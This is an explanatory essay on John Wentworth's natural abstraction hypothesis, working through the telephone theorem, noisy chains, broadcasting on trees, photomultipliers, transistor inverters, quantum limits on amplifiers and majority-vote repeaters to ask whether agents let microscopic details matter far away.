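# Agents as Amplifiers: When Acting Makes Microscopic Detail Matter Far Away

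## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

An abstraction is a short description of a system that keeps a few facts about it and drops the rest. *Public Static*, an essay on how to define abstraction formally, begins with the usual example, a gas with a huge number of particles. A physicist can ignore the individual particles, keep a few statistics such as their number and average energy, and still predict the pressure very precisely. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), proposes that the structure of the physical world leads many different kinds of mind to roughly the same summaries. This is his natural abstraction hypothesis. Much of his case depends on the claim that nearly all the fine detail of a thing makes no difference to anything far away.

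People who measure fine details and then act on them look like a counterexample. A commenter, aysja, described a very simple case under Wentworth's LessWrong post *Optimization at a Distance* (2022). Wentworth argues there that an agent differs from a rock because it steers things far from itself, whereas a rock thrown into a room leaves the room much as it was. The commenter pointed out that a rock can matter a long way off if it is paired with a person who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state. Suppose the person checks whether one particular atom sits to the left or the right of its neighbour, and the buttons open or shut a sluice gate ten miles away. A farmer at the river can then tell the atom's position from the water level, though the rock hasn't changed and nobody there could have learned anything about that atom before the person arrived.

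Aysja wanted to know whether to count the person, the rock, or both together as the agent. Wentworth replied that his post only laid some groundwork and did not try to settle that. Although neither of them said so, the case also looks like a problem for natural abstractions, because a good summary of a rock should leave out facts like the position of one atom.

### The argument that the rock puts in doubt

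Wentworth explains his reasoning in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, where Daniel Filan interviews him about natural abstractions. Put simply, the argument is as follows.

1. Physical influence is local. A thing acts directly only on what is next to it in space and time, and it reaches anything further off through whatever lies between.
2. Each step along the way adds noise, so most facts about the source become harder to recover.
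3. After many steps, the only facts left are the few that came through every step nearly intact. Together they make a short summary of the source.
4. Everyone far from the source has that summary to go on and nothing else, and anyone who wants to influence distant things has to work through a summary of the same sort. Different minds therefore end up with the same abstractions.

The step from noise to a short summary relies on Wentworth's telephone theorem, which says roughly that information survives a very long chain only if the later links conserve it almost perfectly. "Far away" means separated by many intermediate steps, not by a set physical distance. Wentworth pictures the source inside a series of nested shells. Each shell is a Markov blanket, which is a boundary through which the inside must act to affect the outside. The steps can also run through time. In one of his examples, planning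 a party, the actions now are far from the party later. To illustrate how short a summary can be, he tells Filan that a water bottle contains something like a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers are enough to describe its position, with a few more for the lid.

The four steps don't have equal support. A theorem supports the claim about what information survives over long distances, but the claim about minds is still a reasoned expectation. When Filan asked which agents would converge, and how many, Wentworth said the mathematics did not explicitly address the question yet.

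Locality still holds when the person with the buttons is between the rock and the river. Light or electrons pass from the rock to a microscope, nerves carry a signal to a finger, and a wire runs to the gate. The difficulty is with noise, which would otherwise blur the atom's position along the way. The person picks out that one fact and passes it on as an open or shut gate, a difference too large for jostling molecules to hide. A summary of the rock that is useful for predicting what happens at the river now has to include the atom. A different person might have picked a different atom, which is a problem for the idea that the summary is the same for everyone.

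Wentworth's framework covers part of this. He defines an agent's actions as the contents of the summary that flows out from the agent to distant things. Collisions between hair and air molecules mostly don't count, since they affect distant things only through totals like temperature and pressure. Button presses do count, so his account fits their effect on the river. He writes less about how distant things affect the agent. Another commenter, tailcalled, objected that the framework lacked long paths that run repeatedly from agent to environment and back. Wentworth agreed that a model of agency needs influence in both directions, like a combined transmitter and receiver, and thought the extension fairly easy. The example of the rock, the person and the river needs at least this extension, because information from the rock has to reach the person before the person can use it to control the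 gate.

In the same thread, a commenter called Pattern brought up viruses as a case where interactions between small parts have big consequences. Wentworth also conceded that physical smallness is an imperfect guide to how small an interaction is in the sense he cares about. Tiny things can therefore matter, but it remains open how many of them can matter at once and whether the agents present decide which ones.

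### Bits, chains and sufficient summaries

X is the full state of a system. For the rock, X is the position and velocity of every atom. A summary, S = f(X), is computed from X by a fixed rule f and keeps only some of the facts in X. A microscopic detail is a fact about the small parts of the system that the usual large-scale description leaves out.

| Letter | Meaning | In the rock example |
| --- | --- | --- |
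| X | full state of the system | positions and velocities of all the rock's atoms |
| S | summary of X | mass, shape, temperature |
| M | what the agent measures | "left" or "right", as the microscope shows it |
| A | what the agent does | which button the person presses |
| Y | state of a distant part of the world | water level ten miles away |

The agent's policy is the rule that turns M into A. Writing it as a probability, P(A | M), allows for an agent who hesitates or makes mistakes.

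Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left after learning Y. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out heads or tails. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the call. If the caller is always right, the call carries 1 bit about the coin, and if the caller guesses at random, it carries 0. A caller who always lies also conveys 1 bit, because mutual information measures how much a listener could work out, and a listener who knows the caller lies can reverse the call.

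Suppose now that the caller has poor eyesight and is right nine times in ten. After hearing "heads", a listener still faces a 90/10 uncertainty, which comes to

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The call therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. One error in ten costs almost half the information.

Now a second person hears the first call and repeats it into the next room, also correctly nine times in ten. The final call matches the coin if both people are right or both are wrong, so it is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same formula gives 0.680 bits of remaining uncertainty, so 0.320 bits get through.

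The coin, the first call and the second call form a Markov chain, which means that once somebody knows the middle variable, the first one tells nothing further about the last. The second person never saw the coin and has only the first call to work with. In the letters above, X → M → A is a Markov chain when P(A | M, X) = P(A | M): the agent's action depends on the system only through the measurement. For every such chain there is a result called the data-processing inequality,

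I(X;A) ≤ I(X;M).

Processing cannot add information about the source. The proof is short. Take the information that M and A together carry about X, and split it up in two ways:

I(X; M,A) = I(X;M) + I(X;A | M) = I(X;A) + I(X;M | A).

A term such as I(X;A | M) is the information that A adds about X for someone who already knows M. In a Markov chain that term is zero. Since I(X;M | A), like all mutual information, is never negative, I(X;M) must be at least as large as I(X;A). The proof doesn't depend on what the agent is like, so a cleverer person or a faster computer faces the same limit.

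If the person is the only route from the rock to the river, the whole chain is X → M → A → Y, and

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;A) ≤ I(X;M).

So the person creates no information about the rock. The gate may move tons of water, but nobody can learn more about the atom from the river than the microscope picked up. An amplifier is a system in which a small difference in a selected input produces a large difference in output, using energy from elsewhere (in this case, the motor on the gate). The word can mislead because an amplifier enlarges the effect of its input without adding information about it. The person preserves a fact that would otherwise have been lost on the way to the river.

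A channel is any chain of physical influence through which one variable carries information about another. The route through the microscope, the finger and the gate is an agent-created channel, because it exists only while somebody measures the atom and acts on the result. There are usually other channels too. A hot rock, for example, warms the air around it whether or not anyone is looking. If X affects Y only through the ordinary summary S and the agent's action A, the limit becomes I(X;Y) ≤ I(X; S,A), with S and A taken together.

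Finally, S is a sufficient summary of X for Y if X gives no further information about Y once S is known, that is, if I(X;Y | S) = 0. The idea comes from statistics. Wentworth's example in the AXRP interview is a series of independent measurements of one quantity with normally distributed noise. However many measurements there are, their mean and standard deviation contain all the information they give about that quantity.

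Under this definition, the full state X is always a sufficient summary of itself, so the claim that a system has a sufficient summary is empty unless the summary is short. A summary is also sufficient *for* some particular Y. Filan's example is a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other broadcasting the heart rates of everyone inside. Someone standing in the first beam needs a different summary of the house than someone standing in the second. Wentworth agreed that different directions can give different abstractions, and he treats the episode as a summary that belongs to the region of air the signal fills.

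Before the person comes along, the rock's mass, shape and temperature are more than enough to predict its effect on anything at the river. Now suppose the atom is equally likely to sit on either side, whatever the rock's mass, shape and temperature, and that the person and the gate never fail. Someone who knows only the ordinary summary can't predict the gate at all, while someone who knows the full state predicts it perfectly, so I(X;Y | S) = 1 bit. Adding the atom's position to S reduces this to zero. The repaired summary is still very short, since a kilogram of quartz has about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms (1,000 grams at 60 grams a mole is about 17 moles of silicon dioxide, with three atoms to each unit) and the summary includes the position of only one. The person therefore doesn't make the rock impossible to summarise, so the objection has to be about which detail was added to the summary and what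 made it necessary.

### Three claims to keep apart

"Abstractions belong to the world" can mean several things, and the rock doesn't bear on all of them in the same way.

1. **The agent-free claim:** the list of summaries that matter at a distance is the same whatever agents exist.
2. **The given-agents claim:** given the agents that do exist, the list is a fact about the world. An outsider who shared none of their interests could in principle work it out.
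3. **The convergence claim:** different capable agents in one world arrive at the same list.

If the agent-free claim is true, so is the given-agents claim, since a list that never varies with the agents is also fixed for any given set of agents. Convergence needs a separate argument, because two agents might face the same list and still learn different parts of it if one has no microscope or no interest in rivers. They might also agree for a poor reason, such as a shared blind spot, and then their agreement would be weak evidence about the world.

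The rock seems at first to count only against the agent-free claim, because without the person the atom is no longer on the list. Someone who defends natural abstractions can answer that the person is a physical object too, and that anyone who describes the whole scene, including the person's policy, will put the atom on the list. That answer gives up the agent-free claim and relies on the given-agents claim instead. Whether this concession matters much depends on how often agents act this way and how many details they carry when they do.

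The convergence claim is closest to what Wentworth puts first when he states the hypothesis. He allows that some human concepts sometimes miss the natural boundaries, so a single odd concept wouldn't refute the claim. It is also the claim most open to objections such as *Abstractions are not Natural* and *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, and the most relevant to natural latents, a stricter definition of a summary that different agents could share.

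The tests start with what reaches distant places when nobody acts, because we can only see an agent's contribution by comparing it with that baseline. Instruments and circuits come next, since they carry chosen details without having aims of their own. Chaotic systems follow. In these, a tiny change can alter everything later yet leave no trace from which anyone could recover it, unless someone is steering. After these cases, we can count the bits that an acting agent adds, apply the count to a gas with an experimenter beside it, and then judge the three claims.

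## Finding what reaches distant places when no agent acts

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth explains what information reaches distant places when no agent acts, and why the rest doesn't. The essay's title refers to the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. By the end of the line the words are usually gibberish, but a listener might still guess roughly how long the original message was, because players pass on the length fairly reliably even when they mishear the words.

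### Why only nearly exact facts survive

Let X be the state of the source, as before, and let L₁, L₂, … be the states of the nested boundaries around it, numbered from the innermost outwards. Influence has to cross the boundaries in order, so X → L₁ → L₂ → … is a Markov chain.

In Wentworth's example, somebody tries to work out a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The boundaries are successive layers of air. Small air currents are noise because nobody can predict them well enough to subtract their effect. Air further out is also cooler than the toaster, but this predictable drop doesn't count as noise because anyone who knows its size can correct for it.

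The layers can also be moments in time, as long as each layer covers the whole moment, including people's memories. If a complete layer lost some information, no later layer could recover it, by the data-processing inequality from the previous section. A commenter objected that information sometimes disappears and then comes back, since if you miss what I said, you can ask me again next week. But I remembered it all week, so every layer in between contained the information.

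That inequality also gives the first step of the proof. Information about the source can only fall along the chain:

I(X;L₁) ≥ I(X;L₂) ≥ I(X;L₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A quantity that never rises and never goes below zero has to approach some limit, as long as it started out finite. Close to that limit, each new layer loses almost nothing. The loss at any one step is

I(X;Lₙ) − I(X;Lₙ₊₁) = I(X;Lₙ | Lₙ₊₁),

which is what the nearer layer could still add for someone who already knows the further one. Suppose the loss is exactly zero. Then someone who knows Lₙ₊₁ has nothing to gain from Lₙ. Someone who knows Lₙ has nothing to gain from Lₙ₊₁ either, because that is what it means for the layers to form a Markov chain. Both people must therefore have the same beliefs about the source:

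P(X | Lₙ) = P(X | Lₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, meaning that some quantity computed from one layer always equals a quantity computed from the next. In the whispering game, the quantity might be the length of the message. For a sealed box of gas, with successive moments as the layers, he lists the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. He expects chaos among the molecules to destroy all other information. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's research programme, turns his sketch into a full proof that the beliefs P(X | Lₙ) converge as n grows.

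### One bit on a noisy chain

In a longer version of the previous section's coin toss, the result passes through 20 callers with poor eyesight instead of two, so each step flips the bit with probability e = 0.1.

There is an easy way to work this out. A caller who is wrong one time in ten is equivalent to one who repeats the bit faithfully with probability 0.8 and otherwise ignores it and tosses a fresh coin, since the fresh coin is wrong half the time and half of 0.2 is 0.1. The last caller's answer depends on the original toss only if all 20 callers repeat faithfully, which has probability

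0.8²⁰ = 0.0115.

In all other cases the answer is a pure guess. The overall chance of a correct answer is (1 + 0.0115)/2, or about 50.6%, which corresponds to about 0.0001 bits of mutual information.

| Steps | Chance the bit is still right | Information left (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.531 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.320 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.079 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 |

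Once little information is left, each further step multiplies it by roughly (1 − 2e)², which is 0.64 here. Any fixed error rate above zero eventually has the same effect, though a lower rate takes longer.

Information can survive forever on a single chain if errors become rarer quickly enough. Suppose the error rate halves at every step, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and so on. The chance that every caller repeats the message rather than guessing at random is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which levels off at about 0.65. The final answer is right about 82.5% of the time and contains 0.33 bits, however long the chain. Wentworth's heading, "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost", is a little too strong, because the early steps can lose part of the information without losing all of it, and only the later steps have to be nearly perfect.

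Nothing in an ordinary rock helps preserve information about one atom's position in this way. The atom jostles its neighbours, but they are already moving for countless other reasons, and the same thing happens in the next layer out. The error rate of one in ten is only an illustration, but at any similar rate, practically all the information about the atom's position is lost long before it reaches the edge of the rock, let alone the river.

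Information can travel a long way with little loss. Another commenter pointed out that when someone looks at a century-old photograph of a star ten light-years away, the information seems to have covered 110 years in two hops. Wentworth answered that it still passes through a huge number of layers. The light has to cross every stretch of space without hitting anything, and the photograph has to last through every year without fading. It feels like two hops because each layer preserves the information almost perfectly.

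### Copying as a way round the noise

Unlike a single chain, many physical processes make several copies at each step, and the copies can compensate for one another's errors. Wentworth calls this the big loophole in his theorem. In his example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ, say 1 millimetre.

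After 20 rounds there are 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million. Any one of them is the result of 20 cuts in a row, so its error has a variance of 20σ² and it is typically off by √20 × 1 mm, about 4.5 mm. The average of all the pieces does much better. The errors from round k are spread over 2ᵏ separate cuts, so they contribute only σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of the average, and the total is

σ²/2 + σ²/4 + σ²/8 + … < σ².

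After any number of rounds, the average is no worse than a single measurement of the original string with an error of 1 mm. It is also the constraint the theorem requires, because it changes less and less from one round to the next, by less than a thousandth of a millimetre after round 20.

But it never stops changing completely. In an appendix to their review, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that readers who know the theorem from short summaries can easily miss this. The probability that the constraint holds exactly need not rise as the layers go by. It can be zero at every layer, as it is with the string, and the information can still get through.

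A string has a length, which is easy to average. For a yes-or-no fact like "left" or "right", the question is how many noisy copies each step needs. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, studied a tree in which every copy of a bit produces b further copies, each wrong with probability e. Someone then looks at a whole generation at once and tries to recover the original bit. For a regular tree like this one, the bit stays recoverable at any depth if

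b(1 − 2e)² > 1,

and below that threshold the chance of a correct guess sinks towards 50%. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov had settled the regular case in 1995, after two decades in which it was open, and Evans and colleagues extended the result to infinite trees of any shape.

The chain of callers suggests why the threshold has this form. Each step multiplies the information in any single copy by about (1 − 2e)² and the number of copies by b. If b(1 − 2e)² is less than 1, the copies lose information faster than they multiply. This argument gives only an upper limit on the total information, because adding up the copies counts repeated information more than once. Surprisingly, the limit still gives the correct threshold.

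With e = 0.1 and one copy per step, the product is 0.64, and the bit fades as it did in the table. With two copies it is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, so two are enough. Evans and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often the best guess is right, by treating the tree as an electrical network with a resistance R. For two copies and e = 0.1,

R = (1 − 0.64) × (1/1.28 + 1/1.28² + …) = 0.36 × 3.571 = 1.286.

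The chance of a right guess exceeds the chance of a wrong one by at least 1/(1 + R) = 0.4375. The guess is therefore right at least (1 + 0.4375)/2, or about 72%, of the time at any depth. At generation 20 any single copy is right only 50.6% of the time, so almost all of the improvement over chance comes from having a million copies.

If the error rate doubles to e = 0.2, the product falls to 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and the whole of generation 20 contains at most 0.72²⁰ = 0.0014 bits about the original. Both trees have the same number of copies, and in both, each copy is right more often than not at every step. Yet the bit lasts forever at the lower error rate and is almost gone after 20 generations at the higher one. With two copies per step, the threshold is an error rate of about 14.6%.

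Evans and colleagues mention that geneticists use the same mathematics. The tree is a family tree, the errors are mutations, and biologists try to infer an ancestor's traits from its living descendants. A single letter of DNA is a microscopic detail, but reproduction can preserve it for a very long time without anyone measuring it. Small facts can therefore matter far away even when no agent picks them out. A defender of natural abstractions can still reasonably claim that very few small facts can be copied like this, and that the position of an atom in a rock can't.

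Physical space also limits how long copying can continue. Copies in a regular tree multiply exponentially, but the number of places within n steps of a point grows only roughly as n³, and the number on the surrounding surface as n². If there are n² copies at step n and e = 0.1, all the copies at step 40 together hold at most 1,600 × 0.64⁴⁰ bits, or about 0.00003. Evans and colleagues' general theorem leads to the same conclusion. A tree that grows this slowly counts as having b = 1, so any constant error rate eventually erases the bit.

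To do better in ordinary space, something has to combine neighbouring copies at each step to correct errors. Polyanskiy (2020), in *Information and inference on trees*, considers a grid in which each point receives noisy bits from its neighbours and applies a rule that determines what it sends on. He conjectures that in two dimensions no rule can preserve the bit at any level of noise, while in three or more dimensions it can survive if the noise is low enough. Circuits that remove noise before passing a signal on are designed to do something similar.

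Wentworth suspected that some kind of averaging over independent errors, as with the string, is behind every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit. The evidence from trees is mixed. In *Information flow on trees*, Mossel and Peres look at signals that can take more than two values, and replace 1 − 2e with a more general measure of how much each step preserves. Below the corresponding threshold, the number of copies showing each value eventually reveals nothing about the original. In some of their examples, though, the full pattern of which copy shows which value still reveals something, so anyone who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the information was gone. Perhaps some more complicated average exists in those cases too.

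### How much the theorem establishes about summaries

Chan, Lang and Jenner accept that the theorem is true and that the universe has good short summaries at large distances, but they doubt that the theorem does much to explain why those summaries exist. One problem is that the theorem concerns infinitely many layers. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would wipe it out completely before it reached another galaxy. Taken literally, the theorem excludes the gear's speed from the facts that matter at a distance, even though that speed is one of Wentworth's favourite examples of a natural abstraction.

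Suppose one fact passes along a noisy chain with an error rate of 1 in 10 per step, and another passes along a chain with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Both have a limit of zero bits, so the theorem gives the same result for both. After 20 steps, however, 0.0001 bits of the first fact remain, compared with 0.86 bits of the second. After 5,000 steps, the second has practically gone as well. A river ten miles away is at a finite distance, so the number of bits left there is more useful to know than the limit.

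Wentworth fully agreed with this objection and said that finite distances had been a major focus of his work for the past couple of months. In the appendix, Chan and his co-authors suggest looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain where the information hardly falls. That seems a reasonable way to save the idea, because the gear's speed would be a good summary wherever its curve is nearly flat, even if it didn't survive to infinity.

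The theorem also puts no limit on the length of the summary. What survives is P(X | Lₙ), a probability for every possible state of the source, and it can be as complicated as the source itself. If every layer copied a billion-bit file without error, the theorem would hold but nothing would be summarised. Wentworth once wrote that the claim about short summaries was "now basically proven", apart from some loose ends, but later conceded that he had been overexcited. Physics had led him to assume that exact constraints would be few, which he now thinks is arguably false in general. Support for short summaries therefore has to come from actual systems, such as a gas with a handful of conserved quantities or a water bottle whose position takes six numbers.

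Another objection is that the answer depends on how we divide the world into variables. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Their positions share information, because either position reveals which side the other particle is on. But a physicist could just as well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and those two numbers share no information. Wentworth replied that local physics strongly favours variables that each describe one small patch of space and time, rather than variables that mix patches far apart. One of the critics remained sceptical, because a centre of mass plus distances from it is a normal way to describe a large group of particles.

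Wentworth's reply seems good enough for the rock and the river. They are ten miles apart whichever coordinates we use, and we can base the boundaries on that physical distance. The objection is stronger against the idea that all minds must arrive at the same list of concepts, because two physicists could reasonably start from different variables.

A reviewer of the essay raised a different worry. The theorem keeps one end of the chain fixed and describes what can be learned about it from increasingly distant layers. But an abstraction of a rock has to summarize it for many distant places at once. Even if each place receives only a little information, different places may receive different parts, so it isn't clear that the summary can leave anything out.

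Receivers in different places can share a common summary of the source, though it may be long. For a closed boundary around the source, the summary is the set of probabilities the source produces there, Sₙ = P(Lₙ | X). Everything outside the boundary depends on X only through Lₙ, so this summary is sufficient for every place beyond it. Moving the boundary further out can only simplify the summary or leave it unchanged. If a source sent a thousand independent bits, one in each of a thousand directions, the common summary would need all thousand bits even though each receiver would need only one.

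Filan's house with two directional antennas is a small example of this. In the AXRP interview, he suggested that Wentworth's theory didn't handle it well. Wentworth answered that the boundaries can run outward in any direction, and that most directions from the house would contain neither broadcast. He also described a version of the theory without nested boundaries, in which one looks for any regions that share information with the house. The cone of air in front of the antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons* shares the episode with the house, much as the parts of a gear share its speed. Filan pointed out that someone outside the gearbox wouldn't have access to that speed, and Wentworth agreed.

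On this view, an abstraction applies within a region, so the facts that matter "at a distance" can differ from region to region. An abstraction for the river needs to include only the facts that reach the river. It also matters that the episode filled its cone of air because the transmitter, which has no aims of its own, sent it out at high power while plenty of other things were happening in the house.

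## Checking whether an instrument or circuit carries a chosen detail

Devices like the transmitter in Filan's house have to select one detail and shield it from the others, magnify it, and restore it along the way by removing noise. A device can do one of these well and still fail to carry the detail, so it's worth checking each separately. D denotes the chosen detail and O the device's output.

1. To check selection, change D and hold everything else fixed. O should change. Then hold D fixed and change the temperature, the light in the room and whatever else might interfere. O should stay the same. In bits, I(D;O) should be close to H(D), and H(O | D), the uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows D, should be close to zero.
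2. To check magnification, divide the change in the output by the change in the input. This ratio is the gain. Then look for a power supply and cut it. An amplifier stops amplifying, whereas a lever, which turns a small movement into a large one but gives out no more energy than it takes in, never had a supply to cut.
3. To check restoration, disturb the signal slightly partway along and look at it again one stage later. If the stage restores the signal, the disturbance will have shrunk.

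### A photomultiplier, stage by stage

A photomultiplier is a vacuum tube that turns a single photon, the smallest unit of light, into a pulse of current that ordinary electronics can detect. The photon strikes a coated surface, the photocathode, and may knock out one electron. A voltage of about 100 volts pulls that electron to a metal plate called a dynode. The electron lands hard enough to release several more, which fly to a second dynode another 100 volts higher, where each releases several more.

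If each of ten dynodes releases four electrons for every one that arrives, the number at the end is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

If the electrons all reach the final electrode within 5 nanoseconds and flow through a 50-ohm resistor, they produce about 1.7 millivolts, compared with about 1.6 billionths of a volt for the original electron alone. With 100 volts across every gap, the electrons together gain more than fifty million times the energy of a photon of green light. The power supply provides almost all of that energy.

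Most of the selection happens at the photocathode, where a photon of visible light can free an electron but heat rarely does. A light-tight case keeps other photons out. When heat does free an electron, the dynodes multiply it by the same factor of a million, and the pulse looks just like one from a photon.

The number four is only an average. If the count at each dynode varies in the usual random way for rare independent events (a Poisson distribution), the first dynode releases nothing at all with probability e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, and then there is no pulse. The variance of the final pulse, relative to the square of its average size, is

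1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1/3,

so pulses typically differ from the average by more than half. Three quarters of this variation comes from the first dynode, because the later ones multiply whatever it did. The size of a pulse is therefore a poor guide to anything, though its presence is a good sign that an electron left the photocathode. Engineers usually add a circuit that ignores the size and counts any pulse above a threshold. That circuit does the restoring.

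Now suppose the photocathode releases an electron for only one photon in four, a photon is present half the time, and nothing else goes wrong. The tube gives a pulse one time in eight, and the uncertainty about whether it will do so is 0.544 bits. When a photon is present, 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain. When none is present, there is no uncertainty left. The pulse therefore carries

0.544 − 0.5 × 0.811 = 0.138 bits

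about the photon. Twenty dynodes instead of ten would raise the gain to about a trillion, and the pulse would still carry 0.138 bits. The photocathode sets the limit, because the dynodes can't multiply an electron that never left it.

### What a transistor keeps and what it erases

A field-effect transistor is a tiny electronic component in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls how easily current flows between two others. Below a certain voltage almost no current flows, and a little above it much more does, so the transistor can act as a switch. Two transistors can form an inverter, a circuit that outputs a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high.

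Suppose an inverter runs on 1 volt. Near the middle of the range, its output changes ten times as much as its input, but near either end it changes only a tenth as much. Inputs of 0 and 0.1 volts, which both stand for "low", produce outputs of 1.00 and 0.99 volts. A second inverter turns these into 0 and 0.001 volts, and a third reduces the difference to 0.0001 volts. Inputs of 0 and 1 volt stay a full volt apart after each inverter.

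Fresh noise destroys the small difference. This squeezing alone doesn't, because someone with a perfect voltmeter could multiply the difference back up. But if every stage adds a random millivolt or so, a difference of a tenth of a millivolt is soon impossible to find, while a difference of a volt is still obvious.

Suppose the first voltage was equally likely to be any of 200 values one millivolt apart in the low range, or any of 200 in the high range. Specifying its exact value takes log₂ 400 = 8.6 bits. After a few stages, only the 1 bit that distinguishes low from high is left, so the circuit has erased 7.6 bits. It has to erase them to do its job, because the difference between 0 and 0.1 volts is noise that the inverters have to remove.

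Electronics don't make every detail of a chip matter far away. Someone at the other end of a cable can learn the bits but nothing about the exact voltages, as Wentworth's theory would also predict for an ordinary noisy system.

Eight gigabytes of memory hold about 69 billion bits, though, and a program can send any of them around the world. Those bits are a long summary of the chip compared with the six numbers for a water bottle's position, but a short one compared with the chip itself. A gram of silicon has about 2 × 10²² atoms, or about 300 billion for each bit, so the summary still leaves out nearly everything.

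### Noise that no gain can remove

A linear amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number and has no preferred values like "high" and "low". Engineers judge one by its noise referred to the input, which is the noise at the output divided by the gain. If an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 puts out 5 millivolts of noise when nothing is connected to its input, its noise referred to the input is 5 microvolts. A signal of 1 microvolt comes out as 1 millivolt, which is hard to detect in noise five times its size. A second amplifier would enlarge the signal and the noise by the same factor.

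Better engineering can reduce this figure, but quantum mechanics sets a lower limit for phase-preserving linear amplifiers, which enlarge a wave by the same factor g wherever its peaks and troughs fall. The 2008 review *Introduction to Quantum Noise, Measurement and Amplification* credits Haus and Mullen with first deriving this limit in 1962 and Carlton Caves with clarifying and extending their work in 1982.

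Caves, Combes and colleagues (2012), in *Quantum limits on phase-preserving linear amplifiers*, go through the argument. Quantum theory represents the size and phase of a wave together by an operator a, which must satisfy the rule

[a, a†] = aa† − a†a = 1.

The uncertainty principle follows from this rule, and it leaves every wave with at least half a quantum of noise (a quantum being the energy of one photon at that frequency). A perfect amplifier would give a_out = g·a_in. But then [a_out, a_out†] would equal g² instead of 1, which breaks the rule whenever there is any gain. The output therefore needs another term,

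a_out = g·a_in + L†, with [L, L†] = g² − 1,

where L describes the amplifier's own internal parts. L obeys an uncertainty principle as well, so it adds at least (g² − 1)/2 quanta of noise. Dividing by the power gain g² refers this to the input:

added noise ≥ ½(1 − 1/g²).

At high gain the floor approaches half a quantum. For g = 4, the amplifier turns the half quantum already in the signal into 16 × 0.5 = 8 quanta and adds at least 7.5 of its own. At that minimum, the noise grows from 0.5 to 15.5, a factor of 31, while the signal power grows by a factor of 16, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 31/16, or about 1.94. At very high gain it falls by a factor of 2.

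The extra noise comes from the source of the energy that an amplifier, by definition, draws from elsewhere. As Caves and colleagues point out, a wave can't grow unless something else supplies the energy, and whatever supplies it has fluctuations of its own. Some microwave amplifiers come very close to the limit, and *Quantum Noise Limited Nonlinear Phase-Preserving Amplification of a Bosonic Mode* (2026) still treats it as the benchmark for new designs.

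But the limit doesn't apply to every instrument. A wave has two components, a quarter of a cycle apart, and a phase-sensitive amplifier can enlarge one without adding noise if it shrinks the other. A photomultiplier registers the arrival of a photon and discards the phase completely. Both instruments avoid the limit by giving up part of the signal. The half quantum is also a smaller loss than it sounds, because nobody can measure both components at once without extra noise. Caves and colleagues stress that an ideal amplifier loses nothing compared with the best possible measurement of both components.

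### Repeaters and majority votes

Noise builds up along a chain of linear amplifiers. Suppose a signal of +1 or −1 volt passes through 20 stages, each of which makes up for losses in the cable and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 volts. The total noise has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.2 = 0.89 volts, so the final voltage has the wrong sign about 13% of the time.

A restoring stage instead outputs a clean +1 or −1 volt, whichever is nearer to its input. It makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 1 volt in the wrong direction, a five-standard-deviation event that happens about three times in ten million. Over 20 stages, the chance of an error is about six in a million.

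With heavy noise, restoring at every stage can make the final sign less reliable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78 volts, each stage gets the sign wrong one time in ten. After twenty restoring stages the sign is right only 50.6% of the time, compared with about 61% after twenty linear ones. A restoring stage turns both 0.05 volts and 2 volts into +1, which loses the information that the first reading was doubtful. Restoration works only if the noise is small compared with the gap between the permitted values, or if there are several copies to compare.

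A repeater with several copies can cope with an error rate of one in ten. At each stage it sends the bit down 11 separate wires, and each wire flips it with probability 0.1. The next repeater takes a majority vote and sends the winner down 11 new wires. The vote goes wrong only if at least six of the 11 copies are wrong:

462 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁵ + 330 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁴ + … = 0.000296.

The numbers 462 and 330 count the ways of choosing six and seven wires out of 11. After 20 stages, the bit is wrong if an odd number of votes went wrong, which has probability

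(1 − (1 − 2 × 0.000296)²⁰)/2 = 0.0059.

This leaves 0.052 bits of uncertainty, so about 0.95 bits get through, against about 0.0001 on the single chain of callers.

| Copies per stage | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Chance the bit is right after 20 stages | Information left (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 50.6% | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65.8% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 85.4% | 0.40 |
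| 7 | 0.27% | 94.8% | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.03% | 99.4% | 0.95 |

These figures apply only if the wires fail independently and the voting circuit never fails. If one lightning strike flips all 11 wires, for example, they all carry the wrong value and the vote returns it.

The timing of the votes matters as much as the number of copies. Suppose 11 wires ran side by side for all 20 stages, with a single vote at the end. Each would hold about 0.0001 bits by then, so together they would hold at most about 0.001 bits. The repeater uses as many stretches of wire, but it compares the copies while nearly all of them are still right.

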